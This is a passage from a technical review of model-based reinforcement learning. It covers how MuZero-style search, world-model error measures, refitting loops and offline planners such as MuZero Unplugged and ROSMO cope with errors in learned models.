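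$$\lambda_N\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)},\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt N}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}.$$

Since the search picks the highest sum of $Q$ and bonus, and each visit lowers the bonus, the sums for different actions drift towards equality. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares therefore approximate the distribution $y$ that maximises

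$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,y).$$

The search maximises predicted value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty protects the planner from the model's errors without measuring them, because the prior imitates the agent's past choices, and the model is most accurate on those.

The protection weakens with more search, because $\lambda_N$ shrinks. Suppose two actions have priors of 95% and 5%, and the model rates the unlikely one 0.2 higher on the search's scale from 0 to 1. With MuZero's constants, the unlikely action gets about 29% of the visits after 50 simulations and about 79% after 800. The shorter search is safer if the 0.2 is a model error, but if the advantage is real, the prior has delayed an improvement.

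After 2,000 training steps on Cart Pole, He and colleagues checked the mechanism. Searches that used the prior stayed closer to it than searches that gave every action equal probability, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. The check covered only one problem at one stage of training, but the result agrees with their finding about unlikely action sequences. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner with a similar safeguard, which samples candidates around an existing policy's action. This reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

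Guei and colleagues found that the benefit of more search depends on the game. In Go and Gomoku, agents played better with more simulations, and in Pong the number made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. They attribute the decline to accumulated value errors, and the shrinking penalty may contribute. Performance in Go seems not to decline because the value errors fall in both directions. Tree search averages the values it finds along a path, and in Go the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong the errors stayed bounded but were mostly in one direction, so averaging didn't reduce them.

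The evidence from He and colleagues has limits, which they acknowledge. They studied only deterministic problems in which the agent sees the full state, and their agents had none of the auxiliary losses that many later agents use. The results may therefore not hold for other systems.

### How much planning adds after training

If the model limits what planning can find, planning should add little to a trained agent. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much planning adds to MuZero on eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, Hero, a small Pacman variant called Minipacman, the puzzle game Sokoban, 9x9 Go, and three simulated control problems. They switched the full search on or off at different points and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

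| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, switching off search at test time lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points. Test-time search mattered a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 points below the baseline.

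He et al. suggest that the gain may also be small because the policy network had already converged to the best policy, leaving nothing for a planner to improve. One of Hamrick's results supports this. When the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, the median score rose by only about 2 points. If model error had been the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

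Convergence doesn't explain the results on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though. The policy could still improve on both tasks, and planning with the true model found improvements that planning with the learned model missed because of the model's errors.

A third possibility fits both sets of results. MuZero trains its policy network to imitate the search, so the network may have already learned whatever the search could find with that model, which needn't be the best policy. *Dream-MPC* reports that on eight control tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 657 with its planner and 367 with its policy network alone. BMPC, a variant whose policy network learns by imitating the planner, scored 711 and 706. Imitation didn't close the gap on eight humanoid tasks, where BMPC scored 769 with the planner and 428 without, although one task accounts for most of that difference. These averages come from only three training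 runs per task, but they suggest that a small gain from test-time planning is weak evidence for or against the model's accuracy.

Errors in the value network can also make planning fail. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy prior. Scores collapsed, even when the real simulator replaced the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value did much worse than using the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors after actions the policy rarely takes. The search that He and colleagues tested used a learned model without learned values, and it also failed without the prior, so neither the model nor the value network seems reliable on unfamiliar actions.

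Some later work attributes the failure mostly to the value estimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that TD-MPC2's planner collects the data, but the value networks learn to evaluate the policy network instead, so they have to estimate values for actions missing from the data. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from correcting overestimated values and describes this as more important than improving the model alone. The distinction between model errors and value errors is partly artificial in an agent like MuZero, because one loss trains the model and the values together.

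### Which errors to measure

Designers would like to detect a bad model before planning with it. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) compared several error measures on five released TD-MPC2 models of different sizes. Each model was trained on 80 tasks, and the comparison used one of those tasks, making a simulated cheetah run.

To compute the new measure, operator-on-F, Vakalis rolls the model forward five steps along recorded actions and compares the predicted hidden state with the encoding of the state that actually followed. The comparison uses a set $F$ of readouts: predicted reward, predicted value, and the 16 main directions in which hidden states vary. Vakalis divides each readout's error by how much that readout varies across the test data. The Bellman residual in the table is the error in reward plus discounted next value.

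| Parameters | Return | Reward error | Bellman residual | Operator-on-F error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.042 | 2.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.028 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.053 | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.031 | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 0.091 | 6.73 | 2.62 |

Reward error stayed between 0.028 and 0.091 while the largest model's return fell to 0.9. The rank correlation with return was −0.90 for operator-on-F, −0.30 for reward error and −0.10 for the Bellman residual. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher return.

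This result is less damaging to value equivalence than it looks. The largest model also had the highest reward error and the highest Bellman residual, so either measure would have been enough to single it out. But neither measure ordered the other four models correctly, and the best performer among them had the largest error on both. Scaling fixes most of this, because an error of 0.05 is trivial if rewards vary by 1 but serious if they vary by 0.05. When Vakalis divided the reward errors by the spread of the rewards, their correlation with return also became −0.90, and a scaled combination of reward and value reached −1.00.

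The evidence is also thin, since five models in random order would produce a correlation of −0.90 or stronger about 4% of the time. All the returns were poor for a suite whose tasks allow up to 1,000. The problem was specific to running. The same 317-million-parameter model earned roughly 800 to 930 on walking and reaching, where its operator-on-F error was low.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled the errors much more tightly in *Not All Errors Matter*. In their grid world, an agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter (the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open) and six describe distractions. The planner searches up to four steps ahead and scores the predicted states with the exact optimal value function, which ignores the distractions.

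For 48 of their 55 models, they took the true transitions and added chosen amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. The other seven were neural networks trained on data. They measured each model's error over rollouts of $H=10$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

where $s_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state at step $t$ and $\hat s_{t,j}$ the model's prediction. Equal weights $w_j$ give the total error. For decision-relevant error, the weight is how much the optimal value changes when that number changes, so the distractions get zero.

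Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. Two models had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one whose added noise was all on the distractions succeeded 97% of the time, and the other 37%. Which errors are relevant depends on the task. When a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise on that colour dropped from 97% to 82%.

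This supports measuring errors by their effect on value, and a measure based directly on the value of predicted states did equally well on the 48 noisy models. But the planner uses only the relevant numbers, so noise in the others couldn't have harmed its performance. The seven learned models are a harder test, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, succeeded only 4% of the time. It had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted away from the training data.

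Obtaining the weights is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues knew them because they had solved the task exactly. When they instead estimated the weights from exploratory data, distractions received about 40% of the total weight, and the resulting measure was no better than total error.

### What a log could have revealed

The most common check, one-step prediction error on held-out data, would have missed many of these failures and can rank models in the wrong order. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWM on the TwoRoom navigation task. The version with the highest one-step error was by far the best at reaching distant goals. It solved 23 episodes that the originally released version failed, and failed only 2 that the released version solved.

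One reason is that an error shared by all candidate plans may not affect the choice between them. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the two kinds of error by running $K$ plans from the same starting state. If $p_j$ is the predicted outcome of plan $j$, $z_j$ the encoded real outcome, and a bar marks the average over plans, then

$$\frac1K\sum_j\|p_j-z_j\|^2=\|\bar p-\bar z\|^2+\frac1K\sum_j\big\|(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\|^2 .$$

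The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is the error in the differences between plans. Across four kinds of model and four tasks, the shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared error. With LeWM, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Retraining models to reduce errors in the differences brought no confirmed gain in planning success.

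That test needs a simulator that can return to the same state, which a log can't provide. Executing the planner's own candidates, as *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) does, also needs such a simulator. On PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scoring plan succeeded in 56.2%.

Several of the other failures would have been detectable in logged data. Rolling the model forward along recorded actions, and scaling its reward and value errors by their spread, would have shown the growth of MuZero's errors with the horizon and the collapse of the largest TD-MPC2 model. Sorting those errors by how likely the logged policy was to choose the actions would have given early warning that free search was unsafe. But it is hard to find enough examples of unlikely action sequences. If a policy takes each of four actions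 5% of the time, it takes all four in a row about once in 160,000 attempts.

If the log contains successive versions of a policy, an engineer can fit a model to data from the earlier versions and test it on data from the later ones. This reproduces the third test by He and colleagues, and it is probably the closest approximation to planning that can be tested with a log. It requires a log in which the policy improved.

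An average error can also hide large errors on rare events. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 12,000 random transitions, which seldom included picking up the key. Its squared error in predicting whether the agent was carrying the key averaged 0.070 overall but 0.67 at the moment of pickup. The planner therefore never found a way through the door and never reached the goal. Measuring the error at pickups separately would have revealed the problem, provided that someone knew pickups mattered and the log contained a few.

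Some signs of model error can be measured without knowing the real outcome. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model on 200 tasks and found that its errors concentrated where data were sparse. Three signals tracked the errors on about 9,000 held-out sequences: how much a predicted state changed when decoded to an image and encoded again, how much the prediction shifted while the model generated it, and how much predictions varied with the random seed. These sequences came from recorded behaviour, but on plans selected by a search, Tian and colleagues found that most novelty scores did little better than guessing.

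In the cart problem, the log recorded no contact with the missing wall, but an engineer could still have noticed that the planner was steering the cart towards a part of the track with no data. The engineer would then have known that the model was untested there, but not whether it was wrong.

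## Refitting the model as the policy improves

An engineer who can still collect data can update the model whenever the policy changes. A decision-aware model goes out of date when the value function it was fitted to changes, or when the new policy takes actions or reaches states missing from the data. Old transitions are often enough to fix the first problem, but the second requires new ones.

### Fitting to the current value estimate

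Farahmand's iterative method, from 2018, deals with changing values by using each model for only one round of value updates. It keeps an estimate $Q_k(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state, starting with the immediate reward. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect transitions from the real environment, possibly with the latest policy, and add them to the earlier ones.
2. Set $V_k(s)=\max_a Q_k(s,a)$ and choose the model $\tilde p_{k+1}$ that minimises
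$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(V_k(s'_i)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p(\cdot|s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\Big)^2 .$$
3. Use the model for one update, $Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_{k+1}}[V_k(s')]$, and take the action with the highest $Q_{k+1}$ in each state as the new policy.

Refitting would have repaired the model that confused states *x* and *y*. Once *x* is worth 9, the model predicts 8.6 for *b*, but the recorded outcomes of *b* average 5.4. Refitting on the transitions already in the log lowers the model's probability of reaching *x* after *b* from 0.9 to the true 0.1, the only value that gives an average of 5.4.

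Farahmand proves that after $K$ rounds the policy's average loss, compared with the best policy, is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar C\,\max_{k<K}\big(\|\varepsilon_k\|_\nu+\gamma\|e_k\|_\nu\big)+2\gamma^K R_{\max}\Big].$$

Here $e_k$ is the model's error in the expected value of $V_k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error from doing step 3 approximately, as large problems require. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\nu$ is a root-mean-square average over $\nu$, the distribution of states and actions in the data. The last term is the error from stopping after $K$ rounds. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in front is 180, but after 100 rounds the last term adds less than $0.01R_{\max}$.

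The data distribution affects both the averages and the coefficient $\bar C$, which compares the state-action pairs that policies could reach at each future step with those in the data. If some sequence of policies is certain to reach a state-action pair at some step, and that pair makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient for that step is at least 10. If the pair never appears in the data, $\bar C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

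This is a severe test, because $\bar C$ takes the worst case over all sequences of policies, including ones the planner would never try. The theorem also assumes that every round draws its data from the same distribution, so it can't show any benefit from collecting data with the latest policy, which the algorithm allows. The paper has no experiments.

### Matching the policy gradient

Some planners improve a policy by following the gradient of its return with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. For these planners, Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, fit the model by minimising

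$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)-\nabla_\theta\hat J(\pi_\theta)\big\|_2 .$$

In the version they analyse, the model predicts which states the policy will visit, and a separate estimator trained on real transitions supplies the action values. An error in the predicted states therefore counts only to the extent that it changes the policy gradient. D'Oro and colleagues (2020) pursue a similar goal by keeping the likelihood loss but weighting each transition by its effect on the policy gradient.

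A model can have a policy-aware loss of zero and still be wrong about every action. Suppose the policy in the problem with *x* and *y* chooses *b* three times in seven and *a* otherwise. It then reaches *x* half the time, and the wrong model also predicts one half, because its errors on *a* and *b* cancel. The better action at *x* is worth 4 more than the old one, so switching to it gains 2 both in the model and in the real environment. If the policy then changes to always choosing *b*, the true chance of reaching *x* falls to 0.1, while the model's rises to 0.9. The better action now gains only 0.4, but the model predicts a gain of 3.6.

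Abachi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient error for a new policy grows at most in proportion to how far $\theta$ has moved since the model was fitted. They therefore refit the model regularly on data from the latest policy. In their experiments the models did not go out of date quickly, which suggests that refitting after every step is unnecessary. But small gradient steps change a policy slowly. When He and colleagues tested MuZero's early models on the much better policies from later in training, the models were very inaccurate.

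Their convergence guarantee has the same limitation. It bounds the average loss over $T$ gradient steps by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, a term for the limits of the policy class, and a term proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, a bound on the gradient error. That bound has to hold at every policy along the way, so a good fit at the start isn't enough.

### Data from the planner and data from exploration

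Which data should the engineer collect for the refits? Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer this by comparing the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ with any comparator policy $\pi'$. The difference between their true returns splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

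The middle part is at most zero if the planner finds the best policy in the model. The other two are the model's errors in estimating the values of the comparator and the planner's policy. By an averaged form of the simulation lemma, each is at most $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the model's average total variation error over that policy's discounted distribution of states and actions in the real environment, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

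Suppose the engineer fits the model once, to exploratory data with distribution $\nu$. The known quantity is then the average error on those data, $\bar\delta_\nu$. To turn it into an error on a policy's footprint, one multiplies by the largest ratio between the two distributions, $c_\nu(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$. This gives

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(c_\nu(\pi')+c_\nu(\hat\pi)\big)\bar\delta_\nu ,$$

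where $\epsilon$ allows for imperfect planning.

The coefficient $c_\nu(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because we can't expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The problem is $c_\nu(\hat\pi)$, because the engineer doesn't know in advance where the planner's policy will go. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\bar\delta_\nu=0.001$, and the exploratory data match the comparator's state-action distribution exactly, so that $c_\nu(\pi')=1$. If the planner's policy spends 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, $c_\nu(\hat\pi)$ is at least 200 and the bound is at least 18, which is uninformative because returns can differ by at most 10. The planner is likely to choose a policy that visits such pairs, because a model trained on few examples of them may badly overrate them.

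Ross and Bagnell's remedy is a loop based on DAgger, an algorithm for learning to imitate an expert:

1. Plan in the current model to get a policy.
2. Collect new transitions in the real environment, about half by running this policy and half from the exploration distribution $\nu$.
3. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the model, and return to step 1.

The best policy from the rounds then satisfies

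$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\bar\epsilon+\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c_\nu(\pi')\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ and $\bar\delta$ are averages over the rounds, and $\bar\delta$ measures each model's error on the half-and-half mixture that follows it. The coefficient for the planner's own policy has gone. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.18.

Each half of the data controls one of the two model errors. The planner's data show where the model is wrong about the policy just recommended, and the exploratory data keep it accurate on the comparator. If exploratory transitions made up only a tiny share, a model of limited capacity could fit them less well in order to fit the planner's data more closely. It might then keep underestimating a better policy, and the planner would never try that policy and collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

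The guarantee doesn't assume realizability. Either the loop finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits all the collected data well and the engineer needs a better class. A model fitted once to a single batch can fit that batch well and still lead to a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, using three sources of exploratory data: noise around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added. For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per round. The loop learned to hover with all three sources and eventually outperformed the expert. Fitting to exploratory data alone worked with only one source, and which one worked could depend on the delay in the controls. A method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first but then levelled off, as one would expect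 when exploratory data are too scarce. The loop again did better than either alternative on a harder manoeuvre, circling a point with the helicopter's nose towards the centre.

The theorem applies to models that predict the whole next state well, and extending it to decision-aware models isn't straightforward. Fitting the value function that the planner has just computed would be enough to bound the model's error on the planner's policy, but the error on the comparator depends on the comparator's value function, which nobody has computed. A value-aware loop may therefore need to fit more functions than the planner's current estimate, even with well-chosen data.

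Unlike this loop, MuZero Reanalyze adds no transitions. It recomputes targets to keep the model up to date with the latest values and search policies, much as Farahmand's second step does when it reuses old data. If the latest search recommends a move that nobody played from a stored position, Reanalyze has no data on what would have followed. Ordinary MuZero training gets that data from new games.

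### Correcting plans in a simulator

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the image-based model DINO-WM. DINO-WM's training loss doesn't involve values, so the results are more relevant to refitting in general than to decision-aware losses.

Their first method, online world modelling, uses a gradient-based planner to search for actions that lead from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end. It runs those actions in a simulator, encodes the states that actually result, and trains the model on this corrected trajectory. As written, the algorithm trains only on corrected trajectories and omits the exploratory half of the data that Ross and Bagnell call for.

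The second method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. It looks for small changes to a recorded state and action that make the model's prediction worse, and then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $z_t$ the encoded state and $a_t$ the action, and the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ stay within fixed limits. A single gradient step finds an approximate worst case. The target is always the recorded next state, even when the action has been altered. This trains the model not to react sharply to small changes, which makes its predicted costs smoother and easier for a gradient planner to follow, but it gives the model no information about what the altered action would really do.

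The table shows success rates in per cent. The first number in each cell is for executing one complete plan, and the second is for replanning along the way. The gradient planner uses Adam, a standard optimiser.

| Task | Planner | Original DINO-WM | After online world modelling | After adversarial world modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Gradient | 54 / 76 | 52 / 76 | 82 / 92 |
| PushT | CEM | 78 / 92 | 90 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
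| PointMaze | Gradient | 24 / 68 | 14 / 88 | 70 / 94 |
| PointMaze | CEM | 90 / 90 | 62 / 96 | 88 / 98 |
| Wall | Gradient | 10 / 80 | 18 / 80 | 34 / 94 |
| Wall | CEM | 32 / 82 | 54 / 90 | 30 / 94 |

(The 32% on Wall is Parthasarathy and colleagues' own measurement. DINO-WM's developers had reported 74%.)

Adversarial training helped the gradient planner on every task, with or without replanning. With both adversarial training and replanning, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on the original model in about a tenth of the computing time. The simulator corrections were less reliable. With replanning, they helped the gradient planner only on PointMaze, and without replanning they made both planners worse on that task. The cause may be training on the planner's trajectories alone, but the study doesn't test this. The Wall results call for some caution because Tian and colleagues found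 faulty labels in DINO-WM's training data for that task.

On PushT, the original model predicted planned trajectories less accurately than recorded ones, and online world modelling removed this gap. The gradient planner did no better afterwards, although CEM's single plans improved from 78% to 90%. So the refit seems to have produced a better model that the gradient planner still couldn't search well. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that most of DINO-WM's failures on PushT came from the planner failing to find a good plan.

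### When refitting settles on the wrong model

More data from the right places will not help if a wrong model can achieve a lower loss than the correct one. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can happen with the usual value-aware losses when the model is stochastic and training uses samples of its predictions.

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so its value is 6. The model predicts success with probability $q$. At each training step, the program draws one outcome from the model, takes one real outcome, and squares the difference in value. This difference is 10 when the two outcomes disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expected loss is

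$$100\big[0.6(1-q)+0.4q\big]=60-20q .$$

The true model, $q=0.6$, has a loss of 48. The loss is lowest, at 40, when $q=1$, so training drives the model to predict certain success. If a safe action is worth 7, the planner will choose the risky one, which the model values at 10 but which returns 6 on average. Collecting new data and refitting won't change this choice, because every refit has the same minimum.

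The cause is the extra term in the loss, the variance of the value under the model. A model that always predicts the same outcome has no variance, and here that saves more than the error in the average costs. With two sampled values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a real outcome worth $v'$, the corrected loss, which subtracts an estimate of this variance, is

$$\Big(\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}-v'\Big)^2-\frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{4}=(v_1-v')(v_2-v').$$

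In the example its expected value is $(10q-6)^2+24$, which is lowest at $q=0.6$.

MuZero's loss also trains the value estimates, which causes a second problem when the model is stochastic. Suppose the model is perfect. When it samples the good state, the real outcome is still the bad state 40% of the time, because the two draws are independent. The loss therefore pulls the estimated values of both states towards the average, 6. Subtracting the variance makes the average value correct but doesn't guarantee that each state's value is correct. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning values with an ordinary value update.

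The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic. In the example, it could predict a hidden state that corresponds to no real state and has a value of 6. But many later agents add a loss that trains the model to predict the encoding of the next state. A deterministic model then tends to predict the average encoding, and the value of an average encoding equals the average value only if the value function is linear (up to a constant) in the encoding.

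Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on small random decision processes, with a fixed policy, known rewards and models of limited rank. The corrected version of Farahmand's loss reliably gave the most accurate values, ahead of the uncorrected losses and maximum likelihood, except in nearly deterministic problems. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because its bias depends on how spread out the model's predictions are, and they were widely spread at the start of training.

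They also trained agents to control a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, on seven tasks in total. For stochastic models, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid but made less difference on the dog. The correction mattered less for Farahmand's loss, which doesn't train the values. On the humanoid, a deterministic model with Farahmand's loss did best. On the dog, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones, although the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that the models' randomness makes it harder for the value estimates to exploit model errors. So the bias is a problem for some agents, but switching to a deterministic model is often an adequate workaround.

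### What refitting cannot reach

Even with an unbiased loss and a steady supply of data, refitting checks the model only against policies that have already run. The planner's next policy may again visit states and actions that the data doesn't cover, and the engineer finds out only by running it. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is for the best policy from all the rounds, or for one picked at random. It extends to the last policy only if the distribution of states and actions that the policies visit converges. The loop therefore has to run some bad policies before it finds a good one. This does little harm in a helicopter simulator, where the training runs stopped if the helicopter strayed too far from hovering, but it may be unacceptable with a real helicopter.

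In offline reinforcement learning the engineer can't run the new policy. Refitting to new value functions, recomputing targets and adversarial training all still work on a fixed log, but none of them can show what an untried action does. For any policy that takes such an action, the coefficient $c_\nu$ is infinite however many times the engineer refits. The engineer can still restrict the planner to policies for which $c_\nu$ is small.

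## Keeping the planner close to the logged behaviour

A planner usually fails by choosing actions that the logged policy rarely or never chose. An engineer who can't collect more data can leave the model unchanged and restrict the planner from choosing such actions. This restriction may not be necessary, though, because one well-known agent did very well offline without it.

### Full tree search on a log

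*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced that agent, MuZero Unplugged, which trains entirely through Reanalyze. The agent never plays during training. It runs MuZero's tree search from logged positions and trains on the results, with the same loss as in online training and no correction for the difference between the logged policy and the policy it is learning.

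They argue that a correction can be left out because the policy target for a position comes from a search of that position, so it doesn't matter which move the log contains. They concede that the model can't learn the reward for a move that never appears in the log. The argument also holds only if the search is reliable, which depends on the model's accuracy for moves that aren't in the log.

The main test used logs that an earlier agent, DQN, had produced while learning to play 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and DQN scores 100%, MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265%. The best competing method, critic-regularized regression, reached 156%. It imitates only the logged actions it estimates to be good. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games.

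Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how the agent trained its policy network and how it chose moves. These are the median scores:

| How the agent chooses moves | Policy network imitates the log | Policy network imitates the search |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy network | 54% | 203% |
| Highest value after one step | 159% | 240% |
| Tree search | 170% | 265% |

Searching only at play time, on top of a policy learned by imitation, gave 170%. Training on the search's choices, so that each round of search started from the previous round's improvements, added another 95 percentage points. Repeated search therefore kept finding real improvements on these logs.

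Results with less data were uneven. With 1% of the frames, MuZero Unplugged still beat its competitors easily on three of five games, but it lost almost every point on Pong, where the best competitor won almost every point. It had the best average on nine simulated control tasks, but on the smallest log, 40 episodes of swinging up a pole on a cart, it finished with 343 points, against 869 for the best earlier method. An earlier checkpoint had reached 594, so further training made the agent worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the model and the value function.

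### One step instead of a tree

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues against deep search when data are limited. Each step down the tree applies the model to its own previous output. Once a path leaves the region the log covers, the predicted state, reward and value may all be wrong, and any error in the state carries into the next step. The search averages these values back up to the root, where they become training targets.

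Their agent, ROSMO, trains the same kind of value-equivalent model but looks only one step ahead. For each action, it computes the advantage, meaning how much better the action looks than the state's current value:

$$\mathrm{adv}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(\hat s')-v(s),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the model's predicted reward and next state. The policy network then trains towards

$$p(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{adv}(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)} .$$

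The prior is a recent copy of the policy network, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This target maximises the expected advantage minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. MuZero's tree search balances value against a similar penalty, but the weight on that penalty shrinks as the number of simulations increases, while ROSMO's weight is fixed.

Even so, the target alone doesn't keep the policy near the log, because the prior changes too. Suppose an action has a prior of 5% and the model rates it 1 point above the only alternative. The first target gives the action a probability of 12.5%. If the network matches each target and then becomes the new prior, the action reaches 28% in the second round and 51% in the third. If the 1-point advantage is a model error, the policy still moves towards that action in small steps.

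ROSMO therefore adds a second term to the loss:

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[-\log\pi(a|s)\;\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{adv}(s,a)>0\}\Big],\qquad\alpha=0.2 .$$

This term rewards the policy for giving high probability to logged actions with a positive advantage. The model's advantage estimates still determine which logged actions the policy imitates, and they can be wrong, but the term does not reward actions absent from the log.

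Liu and colleagues made four predictions about where MuZero Unplugged would perform poorly and tested them on catch, cart-pole and mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The logs again came from DQN agents in training.

| Predicted weakness | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Train on smaller fractions of the logs | MuZero Unplugged got worse with less data and did poorly at 1%. ROSMO did better at every fraction. |
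| Randomness | Replace some of the data-collecting agent's actions in catch with random ones | With no noise the scores were 0.98 for MuZero Unplugged and 1.00 for ROSMO. With half the actions random, they were 0.40 and 0.92. |
| A badly sized model | Vary the width of the dynamics network, using 10% of the data | MuZero Unplugged did best with 1,024 hidden units and much worse with fewer. ROSMO was stable. |
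| Search settings | Vary the number of simulations and the depth of MuZero Unplugged's search | It failed to learn with few simulations and did poorly with many simulations and a deep search. Limiting the depth helped a lot. |

The last test is the best evidence that search depth causes the problem, because it changes only the search. The other tests compare MuZero Unplugged with the whole of ROSMO, so the imitation term could explain part of the difference. The result with half the actions random is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.42 for MuZero Unplugged.

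On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%. These scores are interquartile means, which ignore the highest and lowest quarters of the results. ROSMO took 1 hour to reach 150%, and MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours on the same hardware. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues used smaller networks than the original and only 20 simulations per search, so the comparison doesn't show what a full-size MuZero Unplugged would have scored. ROSMO's advantage varied by game. MuZero Unplugged scored 76 to ROSMO's 38 on Amidar and was slightly ahead on Asterix, Frostbite and Gravitar.

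Further experiments on Ms. Pacman separated the effects of some of ROSMO's parts. Imitating good logged actions without the one-step target gave the fastest learning at first, but performance then levelled off. The one-step target alone overtook imitation, and the two together did best. When data were scarce, the one-step target was not enough by itself, as one would expect if the policy drifts. Training the model to predict one step ahead instead of five made little difference to ROSMO but hurt MuZero Unplugged badly, since its search still relied on longer predictions.

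### Broad logs and narrow logs

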